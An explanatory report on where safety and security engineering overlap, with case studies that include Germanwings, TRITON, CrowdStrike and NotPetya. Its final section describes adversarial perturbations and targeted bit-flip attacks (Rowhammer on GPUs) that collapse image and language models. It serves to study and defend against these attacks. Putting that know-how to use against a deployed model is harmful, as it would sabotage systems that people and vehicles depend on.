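ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers this kind of hazard under the name "safety of the intended functionality". Engineers look for triggering conditions, such as the photograph, low sun or a shadow under a bridge. They sort scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether they are already known. They try to make the known hazardous scenarios acceptably safe and use testing to discover enough of the unknown ones.

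ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adds guidance for AI models. It covers choosing training and test data, analysing a model's errors, arguing that the model is safe enough, and monitoring it after release. It is a publicly available specification, which requires less agreement to publish than a full ISO standard.

ISO 21448 leaves attacks to ISO/SAE 21434, but both standards may apply to the same photograph. As with the infusion pump's rare dosing flaw, someone who knows about the error can cause it deliberately, in this case by placing a copy of the photograph beside the motorway. Carmakers should give their security engineers the list of triggering conditions, because it is also a list of possible attacks. Threat analyses of driving models are still uncommon. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026) mentions one that included attacks on traffic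 signs, and another study that rated attacks on many driving tasks but did not complete the full analysis.

### Adding up a tree

Engineers often work out how a harm could happen by drawing a tree, with the harm at the top and its possible causes below. An AND gate means that all the causes under it must occur, and an OR gate means that one is enough. Reliability engineers have used fault trees since the early 1960s, and security engineers adapted them as attack trees in the 1990s. *Attack Trees vs. Fault Trees* (Budde, Kolb and Stoelinga, 2021) found that the two have similar structures but differ in their metrics and methods of analysis.

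In a fault tree, engineers multiply the probabilities of independent causes at an AND gate. At an OR gate, they add the probabilities and subtract the overlap, which is usually tiny. Suppose the car brakes fully if the camera model and the radar both report an obstacle, or if the brake controller malfunctions. In any hour, the camera model has a 1 in 100,000 chance of reporting a false obstacle, and the radar has a 1 in 2,000 chance of wrongly confirming it, so the chance of both is 5 in a billion. The controller has a 1 in a billion chance of malfunctioning, which brings the total chance of false braking to 6 in a billion.

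Analysts can use an attack tree to find the cheapest attack. They add the costs at an AND gate, because the attacker has to pay for every step, and take the lowest cost at an OR gate, because the attacker needs only one route. Suppose an attacker must either fool both the camera, for $3,000, and the radar, for $9,000, or break into the brake controller, for $60,000. The cheapest attack then costs $12,000.

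Now suppose the designers missed a third route. A mechanic's diagnostic tool can order full braking, and the chance that it does so by accident is 1 in 100 billion per hour. This raises the failure probability by less than 0.2%, so a reliability engineer could reasonably leave this route out of the analysis. But if an attacker can buy the tool for $500, the cheapest attack costs $500 instead of $12,000, and it would still cost $500 if the brake controller were twice as hard to break into.

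Attackers seem to use such routes. Breier and Hou examined ten published attacks on car components. Seven used a mechanism for debugging, programming, starting up, diagnosing or updating the device, and only four included an attack on a cryptographic computation.

Fault trees and attack trees can both give the wrong value for an AND gate. Multiplying probabilities in a fault tree ignores common causes, such as heavy spray that affects both the camera and the radar. An attack tree adds the costs of the separate attacks, which overstates the total if a single $1,000 dummy car covered in foil fools both sensors.

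Attack trees can also contain probabilities. According to *Model-based Safety and Security Co-analysis* (Kolb, Nicoletti and colleagues, 2021), analysts then take the highest probability at an OR gate rather than the sum. If one route works 30% of the time and another 20%, the result is 30%. This is right for an attacker with a single attempt. If the routes are independent, an attacker who can try both succeeds 44% of the time, the same result a fault tree gives.

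Security engineers can reuse much of a fault tree even if its probabilities are irrelevant to them. They can look for its minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of events that cause the harm. In the car's original tree, one set is the failure of both the camera and the radar, and the other is the failure of the brake controller alone. *Model-Based Safety and Security Engineering* (Nigam, Pretschner and Ruess, 2018) suggests starting attack tests with events that can cause the harm by themselves.

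They give a similar warning about failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), in which engineers score each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, occurrence and difficulty of detection and multiply the scores. A severe but very rare brake failure might score 10 × 1 × 3 = 30, and a dirty camera 4 × 8 × 2 = 64, so the engineers would deal with the camera first. But an attacker can cause the brake failure deliberately, and the occurrence score does not account for that.

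### Levels that measure different things

Standards for industrial equipment also use numbered levels. Safety levels and security levels measure different things, though readers can easily take them for points on one scale. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 defines four safety integrity levels, each with a range for the probability of dangerous failure. IEC 62443, a series of standards on the security of industrial control systems, defines four security levels by the attackers a system should withstand. In 2024, RAND, an American research organisation, proposed five levels for protecting the weights of AI models, the learned numbers that a thief could use to run the model.

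| Level | IEC 61508: dangerous failures per hour, continuous use | IEC 62443: what the system withstands | RAND: whom the developer can probably stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | Casual or accidental misuse | Amateurs |
| 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | Deliberate attacks with simple means and few resources | Professionals looking for easy targets |
| 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | Sophisticated attacks with moderate resources | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
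| 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | Sophisticated attacks with extensive resources | Routine operations by leading cyber powers |
| 5 | None | None | Top-priority operations by the strongest cyber powers |

RAND describes attackers by their people, time and money, which are similar to the feasibility factors in ISO/SAE 21434. The weakest attacker is roughly one capable person with a few days and $1,000, and the strongest is about a thousand specialists with years and up to $1 billion.

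Nobody can convert one of these scales into another. A controller that fails dangerously once in 50 million hours meets the hardware target for level 3 of IEC 61508, but it might accept commands from anyone on the network and so fall short of even level 2 of IEC 62443. The numerical targets are only part of IEC 61508. For design errors, including those in software, the standard mostly prescribes development methods, and it calls for an analysis of security threats if malicious action is reasonably foreseeable.

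### Leveson's single analysis

Leveson disagrees with splitting the work this way. She defines safety as freedom from accidents, and an accident as any undesired or unplanned event that causes a loss. The system's stakeholders decide what counts as a loss, which can be a death, damaged equipment or a failed spacecraft mission. Her definition covers losses from any cause, including sabotage. A hazard is a system state that can lead to a loss in bad enough conditions, and she considers a vulnerability to be basically the same thing.

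In her view, intent only adds some causal scenarios to the analysis. Engineers know little about who might attack a system, but they can list the few losses that would be unacceptable. She argues that they should start with those losses and consider attackers towards the end, because starting with attackers directs attention to the part of the problem that engineers understand and control least. Keeping the system out of a dangerous state also protects it from attackers nobody had thought of, including insiders.

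She also argues that older methods such as fault trees focus too much on component failures, since software can meet its specification and still cause an accident. Her method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), therefore treats safety as a problem of control. Analysts identify the losses and hazards, then draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system. For each command, they consider what happens if the controller gives it wrongly, fails to give it, gives it at the wrong time, or stops it too soon or continues it too long. Finally, they work out how each of these could happen. STPA-Sec, an extension that Leveson developed with William Young, adds deliberate causes at this last step.

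Leveson demonstrates the method on an aircraft's wheel brakes. Pilots can set an automatic system to brake after landing, and one hazard is that it fails to do so. This can happen if the wheel-speed signal briefly drops to zero during anti-skid braking, so that the software treats the aircraft as already stopped. It can also happen if the software does not register the touchdown, for example because the wheels are sliding on water, a crosswind landing has produced conflicting signals or a sensor has failed. To include attacks, analysts only need to add that somebody might forge, delay or block the same signals, or cut the power to the sensors.

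The system can also send the right command but have no effect. The brakes may already be in an alternate mode that bypasses the automatic system, or the hydraulic pressure may be too low. An attacker could cause the same failure by injecting a command that switches the brakes to the alternate mode.

Her best-known example is Stuxnet, malware that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant and was discovered in 2010. The hazard was that the centrifuges would spin too fast. In her analysis, the control system sent a command to speed them up when they were already at their maximum speed, because its information about their speed was wrong. A sensor fault, a programming error or an attacker could have made that information wrong. A mechanical limiter would have prevented the excess speed in all three cases, and an analogue speed gauge could have warned the operators.

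### Testing the argument

The argument works well for a mechanical limiter, which works without reading any data that an attacker could forge. Many other safety mechanisms are less robust. Some car processors, for example, run each program on two cores in lockstep and compare the results, which catches most random faults. Breier and Hou cite research in which attackers could disturb lockstep processors certified for ASIL D by injecting faults.

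A limiter also suits centrifuges because they never need to exceed their maximum speed. A car, however, sometimes needs to brake fully on a motorway, so no simple barrier can forbid it. The car must rely on sensor data to judge whether there really is a lorry ahead, and an attacker may be able to influence that data. Requiring the radar to confirm the obstacle would prevent many false stops, whether caused by accident or by attack. But an attacker could then jam the radar to prevent the car from braking for a real lorry.

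Attackers may also attack the safeguard itself. According to Ralph Langner, a specialist in control-system security, an earlier version of Stuxnet manipulated valves in the plant's pressure-protection system to raise the pressure in the centrifuges. A speed limiter would not have helped, because the malware did not alter the centrifuges' speed. Nigam and colleagues warn that an attacker can tamper with the voter in a redundant system. In 2017 the TRITON malware targeted the safety controller of a petrochemical plant. In *Security Informed Safety*, Netkachova and Bloomfield find more generally that security threats challenge the independence of safety barriers.

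Leveson could reply that analysts should include each safeguard in the control diagram and examine how it might fail, and her scenario about the alternate braking mode already does something like this. They would treat pressure as another hazard, with its own mechanical relief valve. This is a good answer for finding scenarios, but it makes intent more important to the design than she suggests. Safeguards that are independent in ordinary use may not be independent under attack, so engineers have to know which attacks they expect each one to survive.

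STPA also does not tell a team which scenario to deal with first. It produces a list, which for the braking car might include a misread shadow, a damaged camera, a projected image and a forged message to the brakes. The published tool would make the projected image much more urgent, but the list would stay the same. Ranking does not require guessed probabilities, however. Breier and Hou say that one attack dominates another if it can cause at least the same damage and is no harder on any of the five feasibility factors. An open debugging port that exposes a key dominates a laboratory attack that recovers the same key, so the carmaker should close the port first.

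### Who compared the methods

Most of the evidence that joint analysis works better comes from people close to the methods. Leveson writes that researchers and companies have compared the approach she developed with traditional ones about a hundred times, and that hers was better every time. Such a uniform record may partly reflect which comparisons people chose to run and report.

Wei and Madnick, also at MIT, compared STPA-Sec with another joint method, CHASSIS, on a system that updates car software over the air. *Data-Flow-Based Extension of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)* (2020) reports that STPA-Sec identified more hazards in that comparison, while CHASSIS was better suited to analysing the information lifecycle. The paper, which promotes its own extension of STPA-Sec, adds that STPA-Sec may overlook security problems that do not affect safety, such as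 a loss of confidentiality. This limitation comes more from how analysts apply the method than from Leveson's definition, under which stakeholders could count leaked data as a loss.

A count of hazards is also a weak measure, because ten minor hazards count for more than one fatal hazard. A fairer test would give separate teams the same system and amount of time, then have independent attackers try to break the resulting designs. *A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* (2016) describes a University of Stuttgart study with some of these features, in which 21 students applied STPA, fault trees and FMEA to train doors, aircraft collision avoidance and antilock brakes. But the students were looking for safety requirements, so the experiment did not test how well any of the methods finds attacks.

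Kolb and colleagues surveyed 14 ways of modelling safety and security together, without promoting a method of their own. Most combined or extended fault trees and attack trees, and none introduced new constructs for the interactions between safety and security. Their running example is a locked door, which keeps burglars out but traps people inside during a fire. A joint model can show both effects, but it has no special metric for deciding how much fire risk to accept in exchange for less burglary.

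A carmaker can get some of the benefits without merging the analyses. *SaSeVAL* (2021) describes a cross-check in which safety experts compare the hazards in their analysis with the damage scenarios from the threat analysis. For the braking car, the cross-check could reveal an attack that stops thousands of vehicles at once. ISO 26262's exposure and controllability ratings describe one car and the traffic around it, so the safety engineers might not have considered what would happen if the stopped vehicles blocked ambulances.

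## Shutdown, updates and recovery

Engineers design many machines to stop when something goes wrong. Stopping is the most common safe state, the condition a system enters on a fault so that nobody gets hurt. For example, a train brakes if the air pressure in its brake pipe drops, and a refinery cuts the fuel to a furnace that gets too hot. But an attacker can use the same mechanism to stop the train by letting air out of the pipe.

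StJohn-Green writes in *If It Is Not Secure, It Is Not Safe* that safety engineers want systems to fail safe, while security engineers want them to fail secure. When the power goes out, a fail-safe lock opens so that people can leave, while a fail-secure lock stays shut so that a thief cannot get in by cutting a cable.

Embedded Computing Design's *Identify the differences between safety and security, guard against interactions* (2018) describes an alarm system that opens a building's doors for an evacuation. An attacker could set off the alarm and walk in. A hospital can avoid most of this problem by fitting its fire exits with a bar on the inside and no handle on the outside. People can then always get out without the alarm unlocking anything. Firefighters still need a key, and the bar lets out a thief who is already inside.

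### The Germanwings door

This solution does not work for an aircraft cockpit, because someone outside may need to get in if the pilots pass out. Airlines reinforced their cockpit doors after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and lock designers had to plan for both hijackers and unconscious pilots.

The cockpit door lock on the Germanwings Airbus A320 that crashed in the French Alps on 24 March 2015 had a keypad on the cabin side. According to BEA, the French air accident investigation agency, crew members could type an emergency code if the pilots didn't answer. A buzzer then sounded in the cockpit for 15 seconds, and if nobody reacted, the door unlocked for five seconds. Hijackers might force the crew to reveal the code, as critics noted in a Euronews report (2015), so a pilot could refuse entry by moving a switch to LOCK. This also disabled the keypad for five minutes, and the pilot could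 repeat it. If the lock lost power, the door unlocked.

These arrangements work if whoever is conscious in the cockpit wants to land safely. According to BEA's *D-AIPX Final Report Presentation* (2016), the captain left the cockpit at 9:30:24, and 29 seconds later the co-pilot set the autopilot to descend to 100 feet. The buzzer sounded at 9:34:31, and a minute later someone began knocking on the door. The aircraft hit a mountain at 9:41:06, killing all 150 people on board.

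BEA's summary, *Accident to the Airbus A320-211, registered D-AIPX and operated by Germanwings*, concludes that the security requirements for the door had made it impossible to enter the cockpit in time. But FlightGlobal reported that the investigators still considered an attack from the cabin the greater risk and did not recommend changing the doors. Their eleven recommendations covered matters such as pilots' medical evaluation, support for pilots, and the income they lose if they can no longer fly. The judgement about the doors is reasonable but hard to check by counting hijackings, because strong doors may be why few people try to storm a cockpit.

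### How readily a plant should stop

Many railway and power systems stop whenever a fault leaves their condition in doubt, and Netkachova and Bloomfield warn that this makes them relatively easy to put out of service. In *TRISIS Malware* (2017), the industrial security company Dragos considers a shutdown the most likely result of an attack on a plant's safety system. An attacker needs detailed knowledge of a plant to cause physical damage, but may be able to shut it down just by making the operators doubt their safety equipment.

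Designers can choose how much evidence triggers a plant shutdown. Suppose a furnace has three temperature sensors, each of which misses 1% of real emergencies and gives a false alarm in 1% of months, independently of the others.

| Alarms needed to stop | Real emergencies missed | Months with a false stop | Sensors an attacker needs to force a stop | Sensors an attacker needs to prevent one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
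| One of three | 0.0001% | 3% | 1 | 3 |
| Two of three | 0.03% | 0.03% | 2 | 2 |
| Three of three | 3% | 0.0001% | 3 | 1 |

If a system shuts down when at least *k* of its *n* sensors raise an alarm, an attacker has to control *k* sensors to force a shutdown and *n* − *k* + 1 to prevent one. The two numbers add up to *n* + 1, so unless designers add sensors, they can make one attack harder only by making the other easier. More sensors help only if the attacker has to break into each one separately.

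### TRITON

In 2017, intruders reached the Triconex safety controllers, made by Schneider Electric, at a petrochemical plant in the Middle East. Such controllers detect dangerous conditions and can shut a process down independently of the computers that normally run it.

Miller, Brubaker and colleagues (2019) describe the intrusion in *TRITON Actor TTP Profile, Custom Attack Tools, Detections, and ATT&CK Mapping*, drawing on their company's work on the response. The intruders spent almost a year in the plant's networks before they got into the workstation engineers used to program the safety controllers. They also gained access to the ordinary control system but did not use it to interfere with the plant. They worked on the safety controllers outside normal hours, when fewer people were there to react to an alarm.

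They then installed malware, now known as TRITON, which gave them remote control of the safety controllers. According to the FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022), they used it in June and again in August. Bugs in the malware caused several controllers to detect an anomaly, and the plant automatically entered its safe state. Investigators looking into the shutdown then found the malware.

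The US Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* summarises an indictment against an employee of a Russian military research institute. The indictment alleges that the malware was meant to let the plant run unsafely while everything appeared normal, but accidentally caused two emergency shutdowns instead.

Disabling the safety controllers would have been dangerous even if the intruders had done nothing else. If a control fault would overheat a plant once in ten years, and the safety system fails to respond to one such emergency in 1,000, an explosion would be expected once in 10,000 years with the safety system and once in ten years without it. An attacker who also controlled the plant's ordinary computers could cause the overheating at any time. In *MAR-17-352-01 HatMan* (2019), the US cybersecurity agency CISA considered it very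 likely that the attackers had developed a second tool for that purpose, although nobody had found one.

The controllers' protections mostly guarded against random faults. Dragos explains that each controller has three processors that run the same program and vote. If a flipped bit makes one processor disagree with the other two, the controller takes it out of service. But if an attacker gives all three the same malicious program, they can agree on the wrong action. CISA found that the protocol for reprogramming the controllers required no authentication. Safety controllers also typically came with two administrator accounts that their owners could not remove, so someone could always get in during an emergency. Dragos notes that a moderately skilled attacker could discover these accounts.

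Two other barriers depended on the plant's staff. The intruders could install TRITON only while a physical key on the controller was in the programming position, and someone had left it there during normal operation. Plants should also keep their safety systems on a separate network, but many connect them to the main one to save money or make data easier to collect.

Dragos wrote in December 2017 that the malware did not use any inherent vulnerability in Schneider's products. SecurityWeek reported that Schneider had thought the same but later corrected itself. ICS-CERT's *Schneider Electric Triconex Tricon (Update B)* (2018) lists two flaws in how the controllers handled memory. Schneider maintained that the attack would have failed if the plant had followed Schneider's security advice. This is probably true, since ICS-CERT confirms that the malware needed the key in the programming position.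 But people sometimes forget to turn the key back, and a safety system should not depend on them always remembering.

### Updates that come too late or too soon

Schneider released a corrected version of the controller's software in June 2018. Almost four years later, the FBI warned that plants were still using older versions and remained vulnerable to a similar attack.

Owners of safety-critical equipment have a good reason to be slow to update it. Menon and Vidalis, in *Towards the Resolution of Safety and Security Conflicts*, explain that engineers who change a safety-critical system have to revalidate it, and that more critical systems need more thorough revalidation. If an infusion pump passed 3,000 tests with one version of its program, those results are much weaker evidence about the next version. Security engineers, however, want to install a patch before attackers can use the flaw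 it repairs.

Suppose a hospital can install an update on its pumps today or test it for four weeks first. The update has a 2% chance of containing a fault that the tests would find, and each week there is a 1% chance that someone attacks through the flaw the update fixes. If the fault and the attack would do equal harm, the hospital should install the update today, because the risk from waiting is about 4% and the risk from installing is 2%. If the fault would stop every pump and the attack would stop only one in ten, the hospital should wait.

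A security measure can also conflict with safety when it works as intended. Attackers can sometimes deduce a secret key from how long a computation takes, and Menon and Vidalis mention random delays as a defence. But the engineers of a braking system need to know the longest time each computation can take, and random delays make this harder to determine.

The most disruptive failure of a security update so far involved no attacker. On 19 July 2024, the American security company CrowdStrike sent new detection rules to its protection software on customers' Windows computers. The computers crashed, and many crashed again at every restart because the software loads early in start-up. Microsoft estimated that the update crashed 8.5 million machines, less than 1% of all Windows computers. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed appointments and operations.

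In an analysis published the following month, CrowdStrike traced the crashes to a mismatch between the rules and the program. One new rule checked 21 input values, but the program supplied only 20, so the program tried to read past the end of the list. Earlier rules had not exposed the mismatch because they accepted anything in the twenty-first position.

Cautious customers could choose to stay on an older version of the program, but this setting did not apply to detection rules. CrowdStrike sent those to all customers at once to protect them quickly from new attacks. It withdrew the faulty update after 78 minutes. If it had first sent the rules to 1% of customers' machines and waited two hours, it might have crashed about 85,000 computers instead of 8.5 million, but the other machines would have gone without the new rules during the wait. CrowdStrike has since adopted staged releases.

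Withdrawing the update did not repair computers that were already crashing. Technicians often had to start each one by hand in a special mode and delete a file. If the disk was encrypted to protect it from thieves, they first had to find that computer's recovery key. Windows could in principle have disabled the faulty program after a second crash, and most machines would then have been working again within minutes. But an attacker able to crash the program could have used the same feature to turn off a computer's protection.

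Owners who cannot patch quickly can make the unpatched equipment harder to reach. Dragos describes a firewall that lets data out of a safety network but blocks attempts to reprogram the controllers from outside. Engineers then have to walk to a workstation inside the network to make changes, which is acceptable because they seldom need to. Owners can also divide a system into parts so that engineers need to recheck only the part they update. Menon and Vidalis caution that this works only if the parts do not interfere with one another, and an intruder may be able to break that separation.

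### Recovering while someone may still be inside

Recovery plans usually assume that the cause of a disruption has ended and that the backups are sound. Both assumptions are reasonable after a power cut, but an intruder can make either false. The table compares recovery from a power cut with recovery from a ransomware attack for the hospital server that sends drug orders to the pumps. In the attack, an extortionist has encrypted the server's data and demands payment for the key.

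| Step | After a power cut | After ransomware |
|---|---|---|
| Find the cause | The lights are out | The encryption is visible, but the break-in may have happened weeks earlier |
| Check that it has ended | The power is back | Search the network for stolen accounts and hidden ways in |
| Contain the damage | Usually unnecessary | Disconnect machines, including some that still work |
| Choose a backup | The latest | The latest that the intruder did not delete, encrypt or alter |
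| Restore the service | Restart the same machine | Reinstall its programs and replace passwords and keys |
| Reconnect it | When it works | When it works and staff have closed the route the intruder used |

Suppose the hospital copies the server every 15 minutes and keeps each copy for 30 days. After a power cut, it loses at most 15 minutes of orders. But if the intruder broke in 45 days before encrypting the data, every remaining copy dates from after the break-in. Staff may be able to use recent orders from those copies after checking them against paper charts. They should not restore the programs from those copies, because the intruder may have hidden a way back in.

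Reinstalling programs also takes longer than restarting machines. The hospital might restart 200 servers within an hour of a power cut. If reinstalling each server takes six hours and ten technicians are working at any given time, all 200 take five days. Copying data more often does not speed up reinstallation and can spread the damage. If the ransomware encrypts a file at 13:55, the automatic copy made at 14:00 will also be encrypted.

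Security and safety staff may also disagree about what to do first. Menon and Vidalis note that security staff may quarantine a compromised machine, turn it off and restore a backup, or let an attack continue for a while to learn more about it. Safety staff want to stop any harm immediately, but suddenly turning off one machine can endanger the equipment that depends on it. In the hospital, nurses would need paper orders ready before anyone disconnected the server.

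The intruders were probably still in the petrochemical plant's network when the plant restarted after the first shutdown. The indictment alleges that they were active from May to September 2017 and caused two shutdowns. The FBI says they again broke into a file server after the August attack to find out how the plant had responded, so neither the restart nor the investigation had kept them out.

### Maersk and Jaguar Land Rover

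On 27 June 2017, malware called NotPetya disabled computers throughout Maersk, the Danish shipping company. It looked like ransomware, but victims could not get their data back by paying. The attackers had distributed it through the update system of a Ukrainian accounting program, so installing the program's updates promptly exposed companies to the malware.

Andy Greenberg's 2018 account in *Wired*, *The Untold Story of NotPetya*, describes how Maersk nearly lost the data it needed to rebuild its network. The company had about 150 domain controllers, servers that keep a record of the network and decide who may log in. They synchronised their data, so if one failed, Maersk could restore it from another. NotPetya wiped all of them except one in Ghana, which a power cut had disconnected before the attack. The Ghana office's internet connection was too slow to send the data, so employees flew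 the server's hard drive to England.

Maersk's chairman later said the company had reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers in ten days. Maersk put its losses at $250 million to $300 million. The 150 synchronised copies protected against separate failures, but the malware was a common cause of failure because it could reach any machine that was online. A company can deliberately keep a copy offline instead of relying on a power cut. If it updates that copy once a week, it may lose up to a week of changes, but an intruder on the network cannot alter the copy between updates.

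Jaguar Land Rover, the British carmaker, shut down its systems after an attack at the end of August 2025. Its factories stopped production for about five weeks, and it began restarting them in stages on 8 October. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, an independent British body that assesses major cyber incidents, used a model to estimate that the incident cost the British economy £1.9 billion, with a range of £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion, and affected more than 5,000 organisations. Many of those organisations were suppliers and dealers whose own computers still worked, so a continuity plan that covered only their own systems would not have protected them.

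### Four relations and how to settle a conflict

Engineers distinguish four ways a safety measure and a security measure can be related. The first is dependence, where one works only if the other does. For example, a safety controller can reliably stop a plant only if unauthorised people cannot reprogram it. Another is reinforcement, where a measure for one purpose also helps with the other. StJohn-Green reports that the TRITON malware set off a check among the controllers' three processors, so a feature meant for random faults revealed an intruder. This was partly luck, because malware without TRITON's bugs might not have set off the check.

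In a conflict, a measure that serves one aim harms the other, as when the cockpit door kept the captain out. Measures are independent if neither affects the other, like a plant's earthquake bracing and the encryption of its payroll records. The relation can also depend on who is attacking. A locked cockpit door makes a flight safer if the attacker is in the cabin but more dangerous if the attacker is a pilot.

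Menon and Vidalis recommend settling conflicts between safety and security through defence in depth, meaning several overlapping protections. They assume that no system can be completely safe or completely secure. If designers choose the more secure option, they should add a layer of protection against the safety hazard it creates. If they choose the safer option, they should add one against the resulting vulnerability. A layer against a hazard can remove its cause, stop the cause from leading to the hazard, or make an accident less likely or less severe.

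BEA's response to the Germanwings crash fits this approach. The doors stayed as they were, and the recommendations aimed to reduce the chance of a pilot who was unfit to fly being in the cockpit. Another possible layer was a rule, already in use at some airlines in 2015, that a cabin crew member must enter the cockpit when a pilot leaves. Lufthansa, which owned Germanwings, introduced the rule after the crash but dropped it in 2017, partly because it meant opening the door more often and for longer. An added layer can therefore create a new conflict. Menon and Vidalis left a case study of their approach for later work.

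Adding a layer cannot settle some conflicts between safety and security. StJohn-Green writes that designers may then have to change the wider system, at a higher cost or with fewer functions. Such changes are easiest early in a design, but in many organisations the safety and security teams share no management below the board. He warns that by the time a disagreement reaches the board, it is much too late to work out the details.

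## Random and chosen disturbances of AI models

The camera model in the braking car must handle grainy pictures, and the chip that runs it may occasionally flip a bit in its memory. Engineers can test for both by adding random disturbances and counting the model's mistakes. AI models often do well in such tests, but a much smaller disturbance can make the same model fail if it is deliberately chosen.

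### How far noise has to push a picture

A classifier is a model that sorts its inputs into classes, such as "lorry" and "empty road". It receives a picture as a list of numbers. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has three colour values per pixel, so the list has *d* = 150,528 entries. The simplest classifier multiplies each entry by a weight, adds up the results and reports a lorry if the total is above zero:

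f(x) = w·x + b,

where *x* is the picture, *w* is the list of weights and *b* is a constant.

Suppose a picture of an empty road scores −*m*, so that *m* is the margin by which the model classifies it correctly. Adding *r* to the picture changes the score by w·r = ‖w‖ ‖r‖ cos θ, where ‖r‖ is the length of *r* (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) and θ is the angle between *r* and *w*. The model wrongly detects a lorry once w·r exceeds *m*.

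An attacker who knows the weights can make *r* point the same way as *w*. Then cos θ is 1, its largest possible value, and any change longer than m/‖w‖ is enough.

Noise points in a random direction, which is nearly always almost at a right angle to *w*. To see why, take *d* directions that are all at right angles to one another. The squares of their cosines with *w* add up to 1, so they average 1/*d*, and a random direction typically has a cosine of about 1/√d. Random noise therefore has to be about √d times as long as the attacker's change, and for this picture √d is about 388. (Half of all random directions also lead away from the boundary, so noise in those directions never crosses it at any length.)

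If the attacker's change typically moves the colour values by 0.1 of a level, on the usual scale from 0 to 255, random noise would have to move them by about 39 levels to work, which anyone looking at the picture would notice. Noise ten times as large as the attacker's change would have less than one chance in 10³⁰⁰ of working.

*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) established this relation for linear classifiers like the one above. In a deep network, the boundary between two classes is curved, and a disturbance in a random direction might reach it sooner than a flat one. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) proved that the factor of √d still holds, up to a constant, if the boundaries with nearby classes are flat enough.

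They also considered an attacker with partial control, who can change the input only by combining *k* random directions. If the input has *d* dimensions, this attacker needs a change about √(d/k) times the minimum length. With control of 1% of the dimensions, the change need only be ten times the minimum, which may still be invisible. In one demonstration, the attacker could add only faint copies of three words at various places and sizes. The altered picture looked the same as the original, but the network classified it as a pineapple.

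On four image classifiers, with *k* ranging from all of *d* down to 1% of it, the average measured length was within 10% of the formula's value. Even the smallest *k* tested was far from a single random direction, the case in which the proof requires the flattest boundaries. Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018) later studied purely random noise in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise* and reported that their predictions were accurate for leading image classifiers. The result is therefore well supported for deep image networks of that period. It does not cover fog, rain or a dirty lens, which change many pixels in related ways and need separate tests.

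### Flipped bits in the weights

Faults can also change the model itself, because a flipped bit in memory may alter a weight. Rakin, He and Fan (2019), in *Bit-Flip Attack*, simulated such flips in ResNet-18, an image classifier whose weights take up 93 million bits. The model initially classified 69.8% of test pictures correctly. Flipping 100 random bits lowered this accuracy by less than one percentage point, but flipping 13 chosen bits lowered it to 0.1%, the same as guessing among the 1,000 classes.

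They found the 13 bits by calculating which flip in each layer would do the most damage, keeping the worst of these, and repeating the search. This required full knowledge of the weights but no access to the training data. ResNet-50, a larger network, failed after 11 of its 204 million bits were flipped. Training a network to withstand flips did not help, because so many other bits remained for an attacker to use.

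These networks stored each weight as an 8-bit whole number, so a flip could move it only within a fixed range. Many models instead use floating-point numbers, which have an exponent that sets the number's scale and a mantissa that holds its digits. In the 16-bit format, flipping the top exponent bit of 0.05 changes it to more than 3,000, while flipping the lowest mantissa bit changes it by less than 0.1%. When Rakin and colleagues flipped the top exponent bit of one randomly chosen weight in ResNet-18, the model stopped working. How well a model withstands random flips therefore depends partly on its number format.

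An attacker can flip bits in a real chip with Rowhammer, in which a program reads certain rows of memory so rapidly that nearby cells lose or gain charge. In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) carried out the first such attack on the memory of a separate graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that runs most AI models. They found eight bits they could flip on an NVIDIA A6000, then arranged the memory so that one of those bits would store part of the weights of another user's model.

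They tried four of the bits on five image classifiers. The table shows the average accuracy after the worst of 50 attempts with each bit.

| Part of the weight that changed | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Top exponent bit (first flip) | 71.26% | 0.08% |
| Top exponent bit (second flip) | 71.26% | 0.09% |
| Lowest mantissa bit | 71.26% | 71.24% |
| A higher mantissa bit | 71.26% | 71.24% |

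Each attempt flipped a bit in a different, randomly chosen weight, so the attackers controlled the kind of bit but not the weight. When they flipped the first exponent bit, eight attempts were enough to destroy over 99% of the models' accuracy on average.

A random flip in a 16-bit weight hits the top exponent bit one time in 16. If radiation flipped one bit of a model's weights each year, it would hit a top exponent bit about once in 16 years, whereas the attackers made 50 attempts in around half an hour. They had to share the GPU with the victim and search its memory for weak bits beforehand. They found no flips on two other NVIDIA GPUs, the A100 and the RTX 3080.

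Memory with an error-correcting code (ECC) stores extra check bits that let it repair a single flipped bit in a block of data. ECC would have stopped this attack, but it slowed AI programs on the A6000 by 3% to 10% and used about 6.5% of the memory. *GPUBreach* (2026) found two cloud providers renting out GPUs of this kind with ECC off by default.

According to *GPUThor* (2026), ECC had been enough to stop the four earlier Rowhammer attacks on GPUs because they caused only tens of bit flips per memory bank. *GPUThor* describes a stronger attack on GPUs with ECC switched on. Repairing one flip per block works well if two flips rarely land in the same block. This is a reasonable assumption about flips caused by radiation, but an attacker who can cause many flips may be able to put two in the same block.

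### Critical bits in language models

Language models have similar weak points. *SBFA* (2025) reports that flipping one chosen bit can reduce a language model's accuracy to almost zero. *BitFlipScope* (2025) describes an earlier attack in which three bit flips reduced the accuracy of an 8-bit version of Meta's LLaMA3 8B from 67.3% to 0%.

Random flips can hit these bits too, though they rarely do. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) describes an experiment on OPT-125M, a small language model with 8-bit weights. In each of 500 trials, the researchers flipped each bit with a probability of 3 in 10,000, or well over 100,000 flips per trial. In 474 trials the model stayed below the researchers' threshold for collapse, and in most of those it worked almost normally. In the other 26, or 5.2%, it became nearly useless at predicting text. The researchers examined some of these collapses and found single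 flips that could cause the damage on their own.

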